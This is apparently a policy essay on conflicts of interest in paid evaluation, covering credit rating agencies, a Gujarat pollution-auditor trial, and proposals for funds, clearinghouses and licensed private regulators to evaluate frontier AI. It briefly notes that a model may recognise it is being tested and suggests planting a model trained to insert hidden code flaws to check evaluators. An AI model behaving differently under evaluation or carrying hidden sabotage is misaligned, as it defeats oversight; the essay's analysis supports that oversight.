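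The agencies' other defence is that selling lenient grades would damage their own business, because a rating is worth buying only if investors believe it. Executives at Moody's and S&P said that reputation mattered more than revenue. A study by Covitz and Harrison covering 1997 to 2002 gave this some support, finding that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. If that finding was right, the market's main problem might have been too little choice, and many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve ratings.

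### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn tested that hope on corporate bonds. Fitch had been officially recognised since 1975 but remained small, which suggests that recognition alone isn't enough to attract customers. New managers and a series of mergers then made it a serious competitor. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

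Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in air, water, truck and pipeline transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare changes in Moody's and S&P's ratings between industries where Fitch became a strong rival and industries where it didn't. They adjusted for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year.

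They first found that the older agencies' grades rose as Fitch's share grew. A 14-percentage-point increase in that share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. When they compared each firm only with itself and adjusted for its accounts, this fell to about one in nine. The effect was larger for firms with a lot of debt, which have the most to gain from a good grade.

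The grades also became less informative. Becker and Milbourn used more than 100,000 bond trades by insurance companies to measure how closely ratings tracked the extra interest that investors demanded for risk. The relationship was about a third weaker in industries and years where Fitch's share was at the 75th percentile than where it was at the 25th.

Finally, they looked at which firms defaulted within three years. The table gives their estimates of how much more likely a firm with a poor grade was to default than a firm with a good one. If the ratings are useful, firms with poor grades should default much more often.

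| Fitch's share of ratings | Junk compared with investment grade | B+ compared with BBB |
|---|---|---|
| Low (13%) | 7.7 times as likely | 2.4 times |
| Median | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
| High (31%) | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

The first column of results, which people tend to quote, probably makes the finding look more precise than it is. The sample had only 186 defaults, 40 of them by firms with investment-grade ratings. The second column compares the most common junk grade with the most common investment grade under a different statistical model, and shows a smaller decline. In the most demanding version of the test, which lets the meaning of a rating vary by industry and year, the effect is about half as large and only weakly significant.

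The evidence is fairly strong that competition from Fitch weakened the ratings, though it doesn't give a precise estimate of how much. Fitch chose where to expand, so something else could explain the decline, such as Fitch growing fastest in industries where default was hard to predict. But accounting figures predicted default no worse where Fitch grew fastest, so the firms themselves don't seem to have been harder to judge. Fitch's share also didn't rise with borrowing or profits. Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation too, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all these bonds anyway.

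Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency can gain $5 million by giving lenient ratings, with a one-in-ten chance that investors find out and it loses future profits worth $80 million. The expected loss is $8 million, so it stays strict. If a new rival halves those future profits, the expected loss falls to $4 million and lenient ratings become profitable. The same reasoning suggests that a temporary boom is dangerous, because today's fees are large compared with those an honest agency can expect later.

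Competition can also improve quality. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which S&P's arrival improved the quality of ratings for insurance companies, where there had been only one agency. They also cite research in which competition improved stock analysts' work. Analysts get their income indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. Everyone can soon see whether a forecast was right, while a company bond may take ten or twenty years to mature. Like rating agencies, AI evaluators who work for developers are paid by the companies they assess, and they may wait just as long to learn whether a reassuring report was correct. A government that funds new evaluators to increase competition should therefore first settle who will choose and pay them.

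### What changed after the crisis

In 2006, Congress made it easier for new rating agencies to enter the market by replacing the SEC's informal letters with a registration procedure. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to stop relying on ratings and increased oversight of the agencies, but did little about issuers paying for their own ratings. The SEC studied whether someone other than the issuer should choose which agency rates a bond and reported to Congress in 2012, but issuers still make that choice.

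SEC staff now examine every agency at least once a year. Agencies must publish their methods, their rating histories and standardised statistics on how their ratings performed. In its report on the 2024 examinations, the SEC (2025) said that a senior employee involved in sales at one small agency had discussed with an analyst the need to act on numerous ratings. The agency then held an unscheduled committee meeting to act on them. It denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings, but gave the employee a warning.

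The law forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. SEC staff can check that a rating agency followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures are any good. The SEC says that registration is not a "seal of approval". The Senate investigators had wanted the SEC to rank rating agencies by accuracy, which would have addressed the problem much more directly.

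Financial auditing took a different path after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect them. Every year the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review the files of selected audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. Companies still pay their auditors, and four firms still dominate the market, so auditors face the same incentives that weakened credit ratings. But the board can judge the quality of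 individual audits, while the SEC is not allowed to do the same for ratings. An equivalent for AI would let public inspectors rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests.

### A market that is still concentrated

At the end of 2023, the three largest agencies had issued 94% of outstanding ratings, down from 98.8% in 2007, and received 92% of the industry's revenue. Most of these ratings are for government bonds. Excluding government bonds, the big three's share is about 79%, and smaller agencies are strong in some areas such as student loans. Open Banker argues that counting ratings exaggerates competition, because an agency that rates a thousand bonds from one company counts the same as one that rates one bond from each of a thousand companies.

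Removing ratings from regulation hasn't displaced the leading agencies, partly because private contracts also refer to their ratings. Many pension funds and mutual funds have guidelines that specifically require a rating from Moody's, S&P or Fitch, and some bond indexes admit only bonds that specified agencies have rated. Each investor would have to change its own rules.

Insurance regulation still gives ratings legal weight. US insurers commonly use them to work out how much capital they need, including private ratings that only the issuer and selected investors can see. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. A 2025 Financial Times article, reproduced in Scope Ratings' *ESMA Call for Evidence* (2026), reported on a study in which US insurance regulators compared private ratings with their own assessments. The smaller agencies'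 grades were about three steps higher than the regulators', and the larger agencies' were about two steps higher.

Scope competes with these agencies, and the regulators' assessments may be too strict. Still, one would expect this pattern when a newcomer sells an unpublished grade that lowers its customer's capital requirement. Egan-Jones, one of the two agencies that issue most of these private ratings, applied for recognition in two more categories, asset-backed and government securities. The SEC declined in August 2026, but Egan-Jones (2026) keeps its existing registrations and expects to resolve the SEC's concerns.

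## Paying evaluators from a common fund: an experiment in India and proposals for AI

American companies still choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried an alternative with pollution auditors. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, paid the auditors from a common fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Two recent proposals would pay AI evaluators in a similar way.

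### How plants bought their audits

In 1995 farmers took Gujarat's government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which funds development research and helped pay for the experiment. The High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and send a report to both the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

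The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, firms couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

But the plant picked the auditor and negotiated the fee. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants that reported paying a fee paid 24,000 on average. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

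### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most of them made textiles. For 2009 and 2010 the researchers put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had picked at random. Audit firms received plants in proportion to the number of certified teams they had.
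- A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever the report said, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit. The researchers raised this money themselves.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

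Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' measurements.

### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust, and they put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges took their own measurements, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. It seems that auditors often wrote down a safe number instead of measuring.

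Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of plants just below the soot limit, while the repeat checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the trial. This suggests that changing auditors' terms can make their reports more honest without replacing the auditors, which is encouraging for AI, where most qualified evaluators know people at the companies they assess. But AI evaluators may also hope for much better-paid jobs at those companies, a temptation that Gujarat auditors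 probably didn't face and that a common fund doesn't remove.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of a drop in water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the trial's economists belong, gives the fall as 28%. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it drops to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. They argue that those readings were real, because the same plants had a history of violations.

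Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The board's penalties explain why. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. So honest reports changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear these penalties. Better reports on AI models may likewise achieve little unless a regulator, customer or insurer acts on unfavourable results.

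### Why nobody knows which part worked

The researchers introduced the new system as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. They also expected some parts to fail on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with occasional repeat checks. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money without visiting the plants. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, randomly assigned auditors still wouldn't measure.

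Two findings suggest that the repeat checks mattered. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when firms began to receive pay for accuracy, which depended on those checks. Firms that had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check those readings too. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the main results. Proposals for AI tend to put more emphasis on who chooses and pays the evaluator than on repeat checks.

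### What Gujarat kept

The pollution board approved the reforms in 2012, but it also needed the High Court's permission, which took until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed fee.

At the time, J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would also be double-checked. 3ie found that by 2019 this still wasn't happening on site. Officials were reviewing the audit reports instead of sending anyone to measure again. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. The trial's 80% reduction came from a system with repeat checks, so one can't assume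 that the statewide scheme does as well without them.

The cheaper parts of the reform have lasted. The board was still allotting auditors by "randomization" for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but didn't adopt it, partly because they had no system of outside auditors to reform. India's national audit rules of 2025 now provide for random assignment, although Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* questions whether there will be enough capable and independent auditors. At the end of 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

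Gujarat is therefore a modest success for early outside funding. Donors paid for two years of better audits. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost at about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. The state then passed the cost of audits back to the plants. The market no longer depends on donors, but it exists only because the law requires plants to buy audits.

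### A fund paid for by developers

Writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer might pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, this would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Philanthropists could also contribute.

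The fund would choose the evaluators and pay them, so a developer couldn't reward a lenient one with more work. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement should ease competition regulators' worries about rival companies pooling money. Evaluators would need good security and a record of red-teaming, and would have to move to another developer after a set period. They could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

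Koivula and Tlaie don't propose a scale of fees, which the fund would presumably set, or discuss who may publish the results. Publication matters because a developer that can keep a report private has little to fear from an honest one. In Gujarat the auditor's report went to the regulator as well as the plant.

Their precedent is the AI Safety Fund, which combines money from AI companies and philanthropists to support safety research. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, initially ran it. This shows that rival developers are willing to pay into a common fund that somebody else administers. But giving grants to researchers is much easier than ordering evaluations of the fund's own donors, because an evaluation might delay a donor's next product, which a research grant is unlikely to do.

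They also cite the origins of TÜV, a group of German inspection companies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The comparison is only partly reassuring. A factory owner could lose the factory in a boiler explosion and so had good reason to want a strict inspector. If an AI model helps criminals break into a hospital's network, much of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients rather than the developer.

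### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026, proposes giving the US government a similar role. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private AI auditors, oversee them directly and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, which is partly meant to give new auditing firms a steady income.

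The memo recommends private auditors over government inspectors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. The clearinghouse has the same problem, because if the White House can pressure an agency that tests models, it can presumably pressure one that accredits the testers. Gujarat's software, which assigns auditors by draw, would partly solve this by preventing officials from choosing a friendly auditor as a favour. But somebody would still have to decide which firms are eligible for the draw.

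If the clearinghouse fully followed Gujarat's example, it would also fix the fee in advance and receive every report itself. A single body that collected the money and paid for every audit would at least know what audits cost, which FedRAMP still doesn't know.

A bigger weakness is that developers can stay out. Even in Gujarat, where the law required an audit, about 30% of the plants in the new system submitted none in each year. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that under the old system the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to submit. A developer that expects a bad report has the same reason to avoid a voluntary clearinghouse. If customers trusted the audits, they might become suspicious of companies that refused to join. Until then, the government could require membership for selling AI to federal agencies, though the clearinghouse would then be voluntary only for companies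 that don't want those contracts.

### Too few developers and too few evaluators

An AI developer could threaten a common fund by leaving it, which no single plant in Gujarat could do to the audit system. Suppose that five developers each pay $30 million a year into a fund. If one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and its managers will know this when they choose the next evaluator. So even the managers of a common fund could become lenient, though towards the whole industry instead of one client.

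The fund could reduce this risk by collecting several years' contributions in advance and refusing refunds. A compulsory levy would be safer still, but it would need a law. Philanthropic money would help only if it were enough to keep the evaluators working when a developer left. One advantage of having few developers is that the fund could examine every major model instead of a sample.

The shortage of evaluators may be harder to fix. Forty-two audit firms worked for the plants in the trial in its first year, and auditors offered to take on more plants than the new system had to assign. If only three teams can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, choosing among them at random doesn't achieve much, because the developer can stay on good terms with all three and may have hired from each. Drawing from a longer list would be worse, because it might assign a hacking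 specialist to a test that needs a biologist.

Assignment could help bring in new evaluators, because a new firm would no longer need to win over a developer to get its first contract. But it can't train them, and Odisha and Andhra Pradesh show how hard it is to copy an assignment system without the auditors to staff it. The *Congressional Briefing* from Fathom, an AI policy organisation that wants a market in AI assurance, urges the government to build this capacity before a crisis. Grants for training would probably have to come before assignment, or at least alongside it.

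Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's affairs take a long time to learn, as a frontier AI developer's surely do. If an evaluator needs four months to understand a company's systems, that takes up a third of a one-year assignment but only about a ninth of a three-year one. Longer assignments also give the evaluator more time to become friendly with the company, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want rotation. About three years might be a reasonable compromise, but the trial provides no evidence on this because it lasted only two.

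### Secret models and missing repeat checks

Measuring pollution requires access to a chimney and a wastewater pipe, but evaluating a frontier model may require access to its weights, internal test results and the staff who trained it. The developer controls all of these, so it can make an evaluator's work much harder without changing the evaluator's pay. Embedding evaluators in AI companies has the same weakness.

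Part of the answer is technical. Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments, like the sealed one AVERI used at Google. The rest has to come from the contract or the law. A developer could promise the same access to any evaluator the fund chose, and pay a penalty if it broke the promise. But it could still leave a voluntary fund, so a legal right of access would be much stronger.

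Even an evaluator with good access may not see how a model normally behaves. Plants in the Gujarat trial knew in advance when their auditor was coming, so they could run their filters properly that day, though repeat checks were unannounced. A developer can similarly prepare for an evaluation, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Those checks are the hardest part of the trial to reproduce for AI. The colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe ten days later and expect a similar number. Repeating an AI evaluation may take weeks, and two careful teams can get different results because they prompted the model differently or gave it different tools.

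A shortage of experts is a bigger obstacle to repeat checks than money. If the fund ordered 40 evaluations a year at $1 million each, repeating a fifth of them would cost $8 million, which is small compared with the $150 million that five developers would contribute. But the repeat checks would need the same scarce experts as the original evaluations.

Checking part of each evaluation would be cheaper. The evaluator could keep complete records, and a second team could rerun 20 of its 200 hacking exercises, chosen at random after the report was finished. This would catch an evaluator that invented results or left out failures, the main problem in Gujarat, but not one that honestly ran the wrong exercises. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks and protect AI companies more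 than people. Gujarat's regulations listed the pollutants that every auditor had to measure. For AI, whoever runs the fund or clearinghouse would have to write the equivalent list and keep updating it, probably under pressure from the companies that pay.

Planted problems could test an evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the client secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI fund could occasionally send its evaluators a model with a known dangerous ability, such as one trained to insert hidden flaws into the code it writes. An evaluator that missed it would get fewer assignments. The method works only for dangers that somebody already knows how to create.

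Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would need more caution than it did in Gujarat. The colleges' readings there were close enough to the truth that auditors who wanted the bonus had to measure properly. If an AI fund paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, both teams might settle on the most popular method, and a team that found something everyone else had missed would earn less. Planted problems are a safer basis for a bonus because the fund knows the right answer.

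The fund would also need independent checkers. Gujarat used colleges that held a different class of certificate and could not audit the plants in the trial, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers and auditors might eventually collude. In AI evaluation, two small firms that take turns checking each other would have an obvious reason to be lenient. A public testing institute that doesn't compete for the fund's contracts would be a better choice, if it could hire enough people.

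## Licensed private regulators: a proposed market and a model of how it fails

A common fund takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would let the developer choose, but only among private regulators that the government has licensed. They first proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), when Clark worked at OpenAI, and give a fuller version in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Both times, Clark worked for a company that the scheme would regulate.

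### Who would do what

The government would decide what result it wanted, such as a limit on how often self-driving cars crash, and private regulators would work out how to achieve it. To get a licence, each regulator would have to convince the government that its methods worked. It could then sell its services to developers. Every developer would have to buy from a licensed regulator but could switch to another. A private regulator would have more power than an ordinary auditor, because it would write the detailed requirements as well as check that clients met them, and could fine those that didn't.

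Hadfield and Clark want this division of labour because they think officials don't know enough about AI to write detailed rules. Companies and standards bodies may know enough, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their rules also often leave the details open. Under one international standard for managing AI, for example, a company must set itself objectives such as fairness but can decide what fairness means in technical terms.

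In theory, private regulators would compete only on cost and convenience. They couldn't win business by protecting the public less, because the government would revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required result. Most arguments about the proposal concern whether that threat would work.

### From announcement to contract

Hadfield and Clark use the example of red-teaming to stop people from using frontier models to make biological weapons. The government would first announce when it expects to license red-teaming companies, and a later date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one. For instance, it might announce in January 2027 that it will issue licences during 2028 and that developers must have contracts by January 2029.

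It would then set the licensing criteria. Nobody yet knows how to measure this risk well, so Hadfield and Clark would start with a general principle. A licensed company's work should justify high confidence that even the best available attacks can't get a model to help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. A group of experts would decide what counted as "high confidence", advise likely applicants, judge the first applications, and then re-examine licensed companies fairly often. The group might add specific measures as it learned more.

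A developer would compare the licensed companies, sign a contract with one and submit its model for testing. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a version in which a developer in good standing with its private regulator is also in good standing with the government, and a developer without a regulator faces penalties.

Hadfield and Clark expect investment to arrive before the duty takes effect, because investors will know from the announcement that there will be customers and when. They think today's nonprofit evaluators would either attract much larger donations or become companies and raise capital. Safety researchers could also leave AI companies to start private regulators. Clark and Hadfield suggested that OpenAI's safety team might become a start-up. These researchers would understand frontier models, but they would be regulating their former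 colleagues, and critics already complain about such ties at the existing evaluators.

The prediction is plausible if investors believe the duty will take effect on the announced date. Suppose a start-up must spend $15 million before its first sale and would then make $30 million. If investors see a 70% chance that the duty takes effect, the expected return is $21 million and they invest, but if a change of government cuts the chance to 40%, the expected return falls to $12 million and they don't. Vaccine manufacturers had firmer assurance because the World Bank was legally obliged to pay them. An announced duty costs the public much less than the vaccine fund did, but a legislature can postpone it, and developers may choose a competitor of the start-up.

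Clark and Hadfield's most encouraging precedent is a medical device programme in which five countries accept a single audit by an approved private firm. Officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. Between January 2017 and August 2018, the number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 to 2,711, and by the end of that period 14 auditors had full or provisional approval. The programme shows that private auditors can serve several governments at once. It is weaker evidence on whether they would invent new tests, because they work to standards the governments chose.

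### A game between auditors and AI companies

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the proposal as a mathematical game to see which payments would make private regulators work carefully. The journal version (Bova, 2024) calls the private regulators auditors.

The game has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to be careful or careless. In the main examples, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a careless one never does. Careful work costs more than clients will pay for it, so a careful auditor loses one unit of money while a careless one breaks even. The companies can tell careful auditors from careless ones, but the government can't.

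The companies race in pairs to develop a new AI capability. Each can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is careful. In one example, an unsafe company works one and a half times as fast as a safe one, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that destroys its gains. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

If both companies are safe, each earns an average of 49, leaving aside a small income along the way. If both are unsafe, each earns 30. But a company that is safe while its rival isn't loses the race and ends up with −1. Both would be better off if both were safe, yet a company that expects its rival to be unsafe does better by being unsafe too. Bova calls this situation the dilemma zone. A careful auditor makes safety the better choice even against an unsafe rival, because it will probably slow that rival down. The safe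 company can then expect 39, compared with 25 if it were unsafe too.

From time to time, an auditor compares its earnings with another auditor's, or a company compares its earnings with another company's, and may copy the other's strategy. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly players respond to the difference. If they earn the same, the chance is one half. Occasionally a player tries a new strategy at random, which either dies out or takes over the whole group. Bova and colleagues calculate how much time the market spends in each possible state over the long run.

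### Paying auditors for what they catch

The government can add to auditors' income in two ways. Under Adversarial Incentives, which the 2023 version calls Bounty Incentives, it pays an auditor for catching an unsafe company. Under Vigilant Incentives, it pays every auditor but takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company.

The table shows what an auditor earns per client, using the values from the main examples. One unit of money represents $1 million, so careful work costs an extra $1 million and the government's payment is $1.2 million.

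| What the companies do | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Vigilant: careful auditor | Vigilant: careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

With bounties, carelessness pays better in every row. A larger bounty doesn't solve the problem. At $2 million, a careful auditor facing unsafe companies would collect an average of $1.2 million and make a profit of $200,000. But the companies would notice that it was careful and become safe. It would then have nobody to catch, lose $1 million per client and stop being careful. The companies could then take risks again without fear of being caught. Bova found that in the dilemma zone, auditors under this scheme end up careless and companies unsafe.

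Vigilant Incentives work better because they pay for deterrence. When companies adjust to their auditor, as in the bottom row, a careful auditor keeps the payment and a careless one loses it. The scheme isn't completely stable, though. If companies become safe out of habit, as in the top row, a careless auditor earns $1 million more than a careful one. Auditors then lower their standards, and eventually some companies take advantage of the weaker audits.

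Bova found that Vigilant Incentives still worked when bounties made up 10% of the money, but the market broke down at 20%. A government might also create a bounty by accident if it rated red-teamers by how many serious flaws they found and gave the best-rated ones more work. A team that kept testing well-built models would then look unproductive. Bova adds that such a system tempts auditors to exaggerate.

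### The size of the reward and the quality of the audit

For auditors to choose careful work, the Vigilant payment must exceed the extra cost of being careful divided by 1 − p², where p is the chance that a careless auditor catches an unsafe company. If careless auditors catch no unsafe companies, a payment above $1 million is enough. If they catch half, the payment must exceed $1.33 million, because careless auditors then keep it more often.

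Bova also found that payments and detection rates can be too high. Very large payments keep auditors looking for unsafe behaviour even where the risk is small and society would gain from faster progress. In the main examples, a detection rate of about 60% brings companies' choices closest to what is best overall, but this calculation counts only the AI companies' own gains and losses. When Bova added harm to outsiders worth 20% of the benefits of the new capability, stricter auditing and larger payments became easier to justify. Much of the damage from a dangerous AI model would fall on outsiders, so governments shouldn't treat 60% as a target.

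The market also depends on a permanent subsidy, although Bova describes it as sustainable. With 50 companies audited once a year, the payments would cost up to $60 million annually. If the government stopped paying, careful work would lose money again and the market would return to careless audits. The subsidy could end only if careful work became cheaper or clients would pay more for it, and the game includes no mechanism for either.

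### Finding out what an auditor missed

Vigilant Incentives rely on the government discovering an auditor's mistakes, and in the table it discovers all of them. If it discovered only half, a careless auditor in the bottom row would keep an average of $600,000, three times what a careful one earns, so auditors would choose to be careless. To prevent this, the government would have to raise the payment above $2 million, or above $10 million if it discovered only one mistake in ten.

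One in ten might be optimistic for biological weapons. A model could have a dangerous ability for years without anyone using it, and the developer might replace the model before anyone found out. Bova points out that successful deterrence makes the problem worse, because it leaves few accidents to learn from. The government could judge auditors by whether they notice smaller safety failures, but that would only work if finding the serious ones takes the same skills.

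Repeat checks like those used in Gujarat would remove the need to wait for a disaster. If public testers repeated a fifth of the audits and found 60% of what the original auditors missed, they would discover 12% of all mistakes, and the payment would have to exceed about $8.3 million. A cheaper option would be to keep the payment at $1.2 million and fine auditors a little over $7 million for each mistake discovered. Bova found that a large enough penalty can eliminate careless auditing except where the risks are very low. But careful auditors also miss things and might leave the market for fear of such fines, which few small evaluators could pay.

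The assumption that companies can see how careful an auditor is, while the government can't, is fairly realistic. A developer sees which files the auditor asks for and how long its staff spend on them, but the government may see only the final report. This gives the government a good reason to demand the auditors' working records.

### Leniency, capture and too few customers

The game assigns companies to auditors instead of letting companies choose, so an auditor never loses a client by being strict. This leaves out one of the main dangers in a real regulatory market. Clark and Hadfield warn that without strong oversight, private regulators might compete by lowering their standards, and they cite credit rating agencies as an example.

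Hadfield answers that a lenient regulator can gain customers only until the government notices, at which point its market share falls to zero. A licence therefore works much like a Vigilant Incentive that customers pay for. But as with the rating agencies, the threat of losing the licence weakens if competition reduces the future profits from holding it.

Hadfield also argues that governments can judge results even when they don't know how to achieve them. This is convincing for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes. For biological weapons, they would rely on the expert group's opinion of the regulators' methods, and forming that opinion requires much of the knowledge the government was supposed to lack. The proposal suits AI products that cause frequent, visible harm much better than it does rare catastrophes.

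Regulators can be captured, meaning they come to serve the industry they oversee. Hadfield thinks private regulators would probably be no worse than public ones at resisting this, and might be better. Public regulation is vulnerable because politicians need campaign money and officials often lack expertise or hope for jobs in the industry. Private regulators could afford more experts, but the companies they regulate would pay them directly, and their experts might also hope for industry jobs. Bova adds that a company would find it hard to collude with many auditors at once, but the game doesn't include collusion, and a developer that can choose its regulator needs to win over only one.

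Hadfield and Clark say that officials could oversee five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies, and that the regulators would report rivals who cheated. The first advantage largely disappears for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers and might have nearly as many regulators. The second depends on regulators seeing their rivals' work, which confidentiality agreements would often prevent.

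They accept that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market. Suppose five developers each spend $10 million a year on licensed red-teaming, and a competent team costs $15 million a year to run. The combined $50 million could support three teams. If the government revoked one team's licence, the other two would have to take over its clients at short notice, so officials might hesitate. In Bova's tests, reducing the number of AI companies from 50 to ten also weakened the effect of auditing. Reducing the number of auditors to ten made no difference, but Bova expects it would if the game included competition between auditors.

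Hadfield and Clark's remedies include limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, such as letting a client take its data to a new regulator. But easy switching also helps a developer escape a strict regulator. Hadfield and Clark also hope that regulators could reach more customers by working in several countries, with each country licensing the regulators it trusts. A small country could rely on a larger one's checks. The 2020 article warns that if too many governments relied on others' checks, they might together spend too little on oversight.

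All these replies depend on a government that is able and willing to act, as the proponents acknowledge. Clark and Hadfield describe how the US aviation regulator let manufacturers' staff do certification work for it. In 2014, one of its inspectors was responsible for nearly 400 such people and reviewed the work of nine. Independent private regulators would have a weaker conflict of interest than a manufacturer's employees, but the government would still have to review a larger share of them than that inspector did.

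### What markets can't provide

Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* describes a variant that uses independent verification organisations. (Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes the idea.) The government would again define the results it wanted and license several organisations to verify them. It could withdraw a licence if an organisation lost its independence or if changes in AI made its methods obsolete.

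They argue that only government can make a public decision about acceptable risk, set minimum requirements for everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and license the verifiers. Insurers, for example, can't price AI risks without clear liability rules. This suggests that early grants alone won't produce a rigorous market, because evaluators can't give themselves these powers.

The variant could start without requiring developers to buy verification. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, if someone sued a developer that had submitted to verification by a licensed organisation, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. A developer that expected this to save it $5 million in legal costs might pay up to that much for verification.

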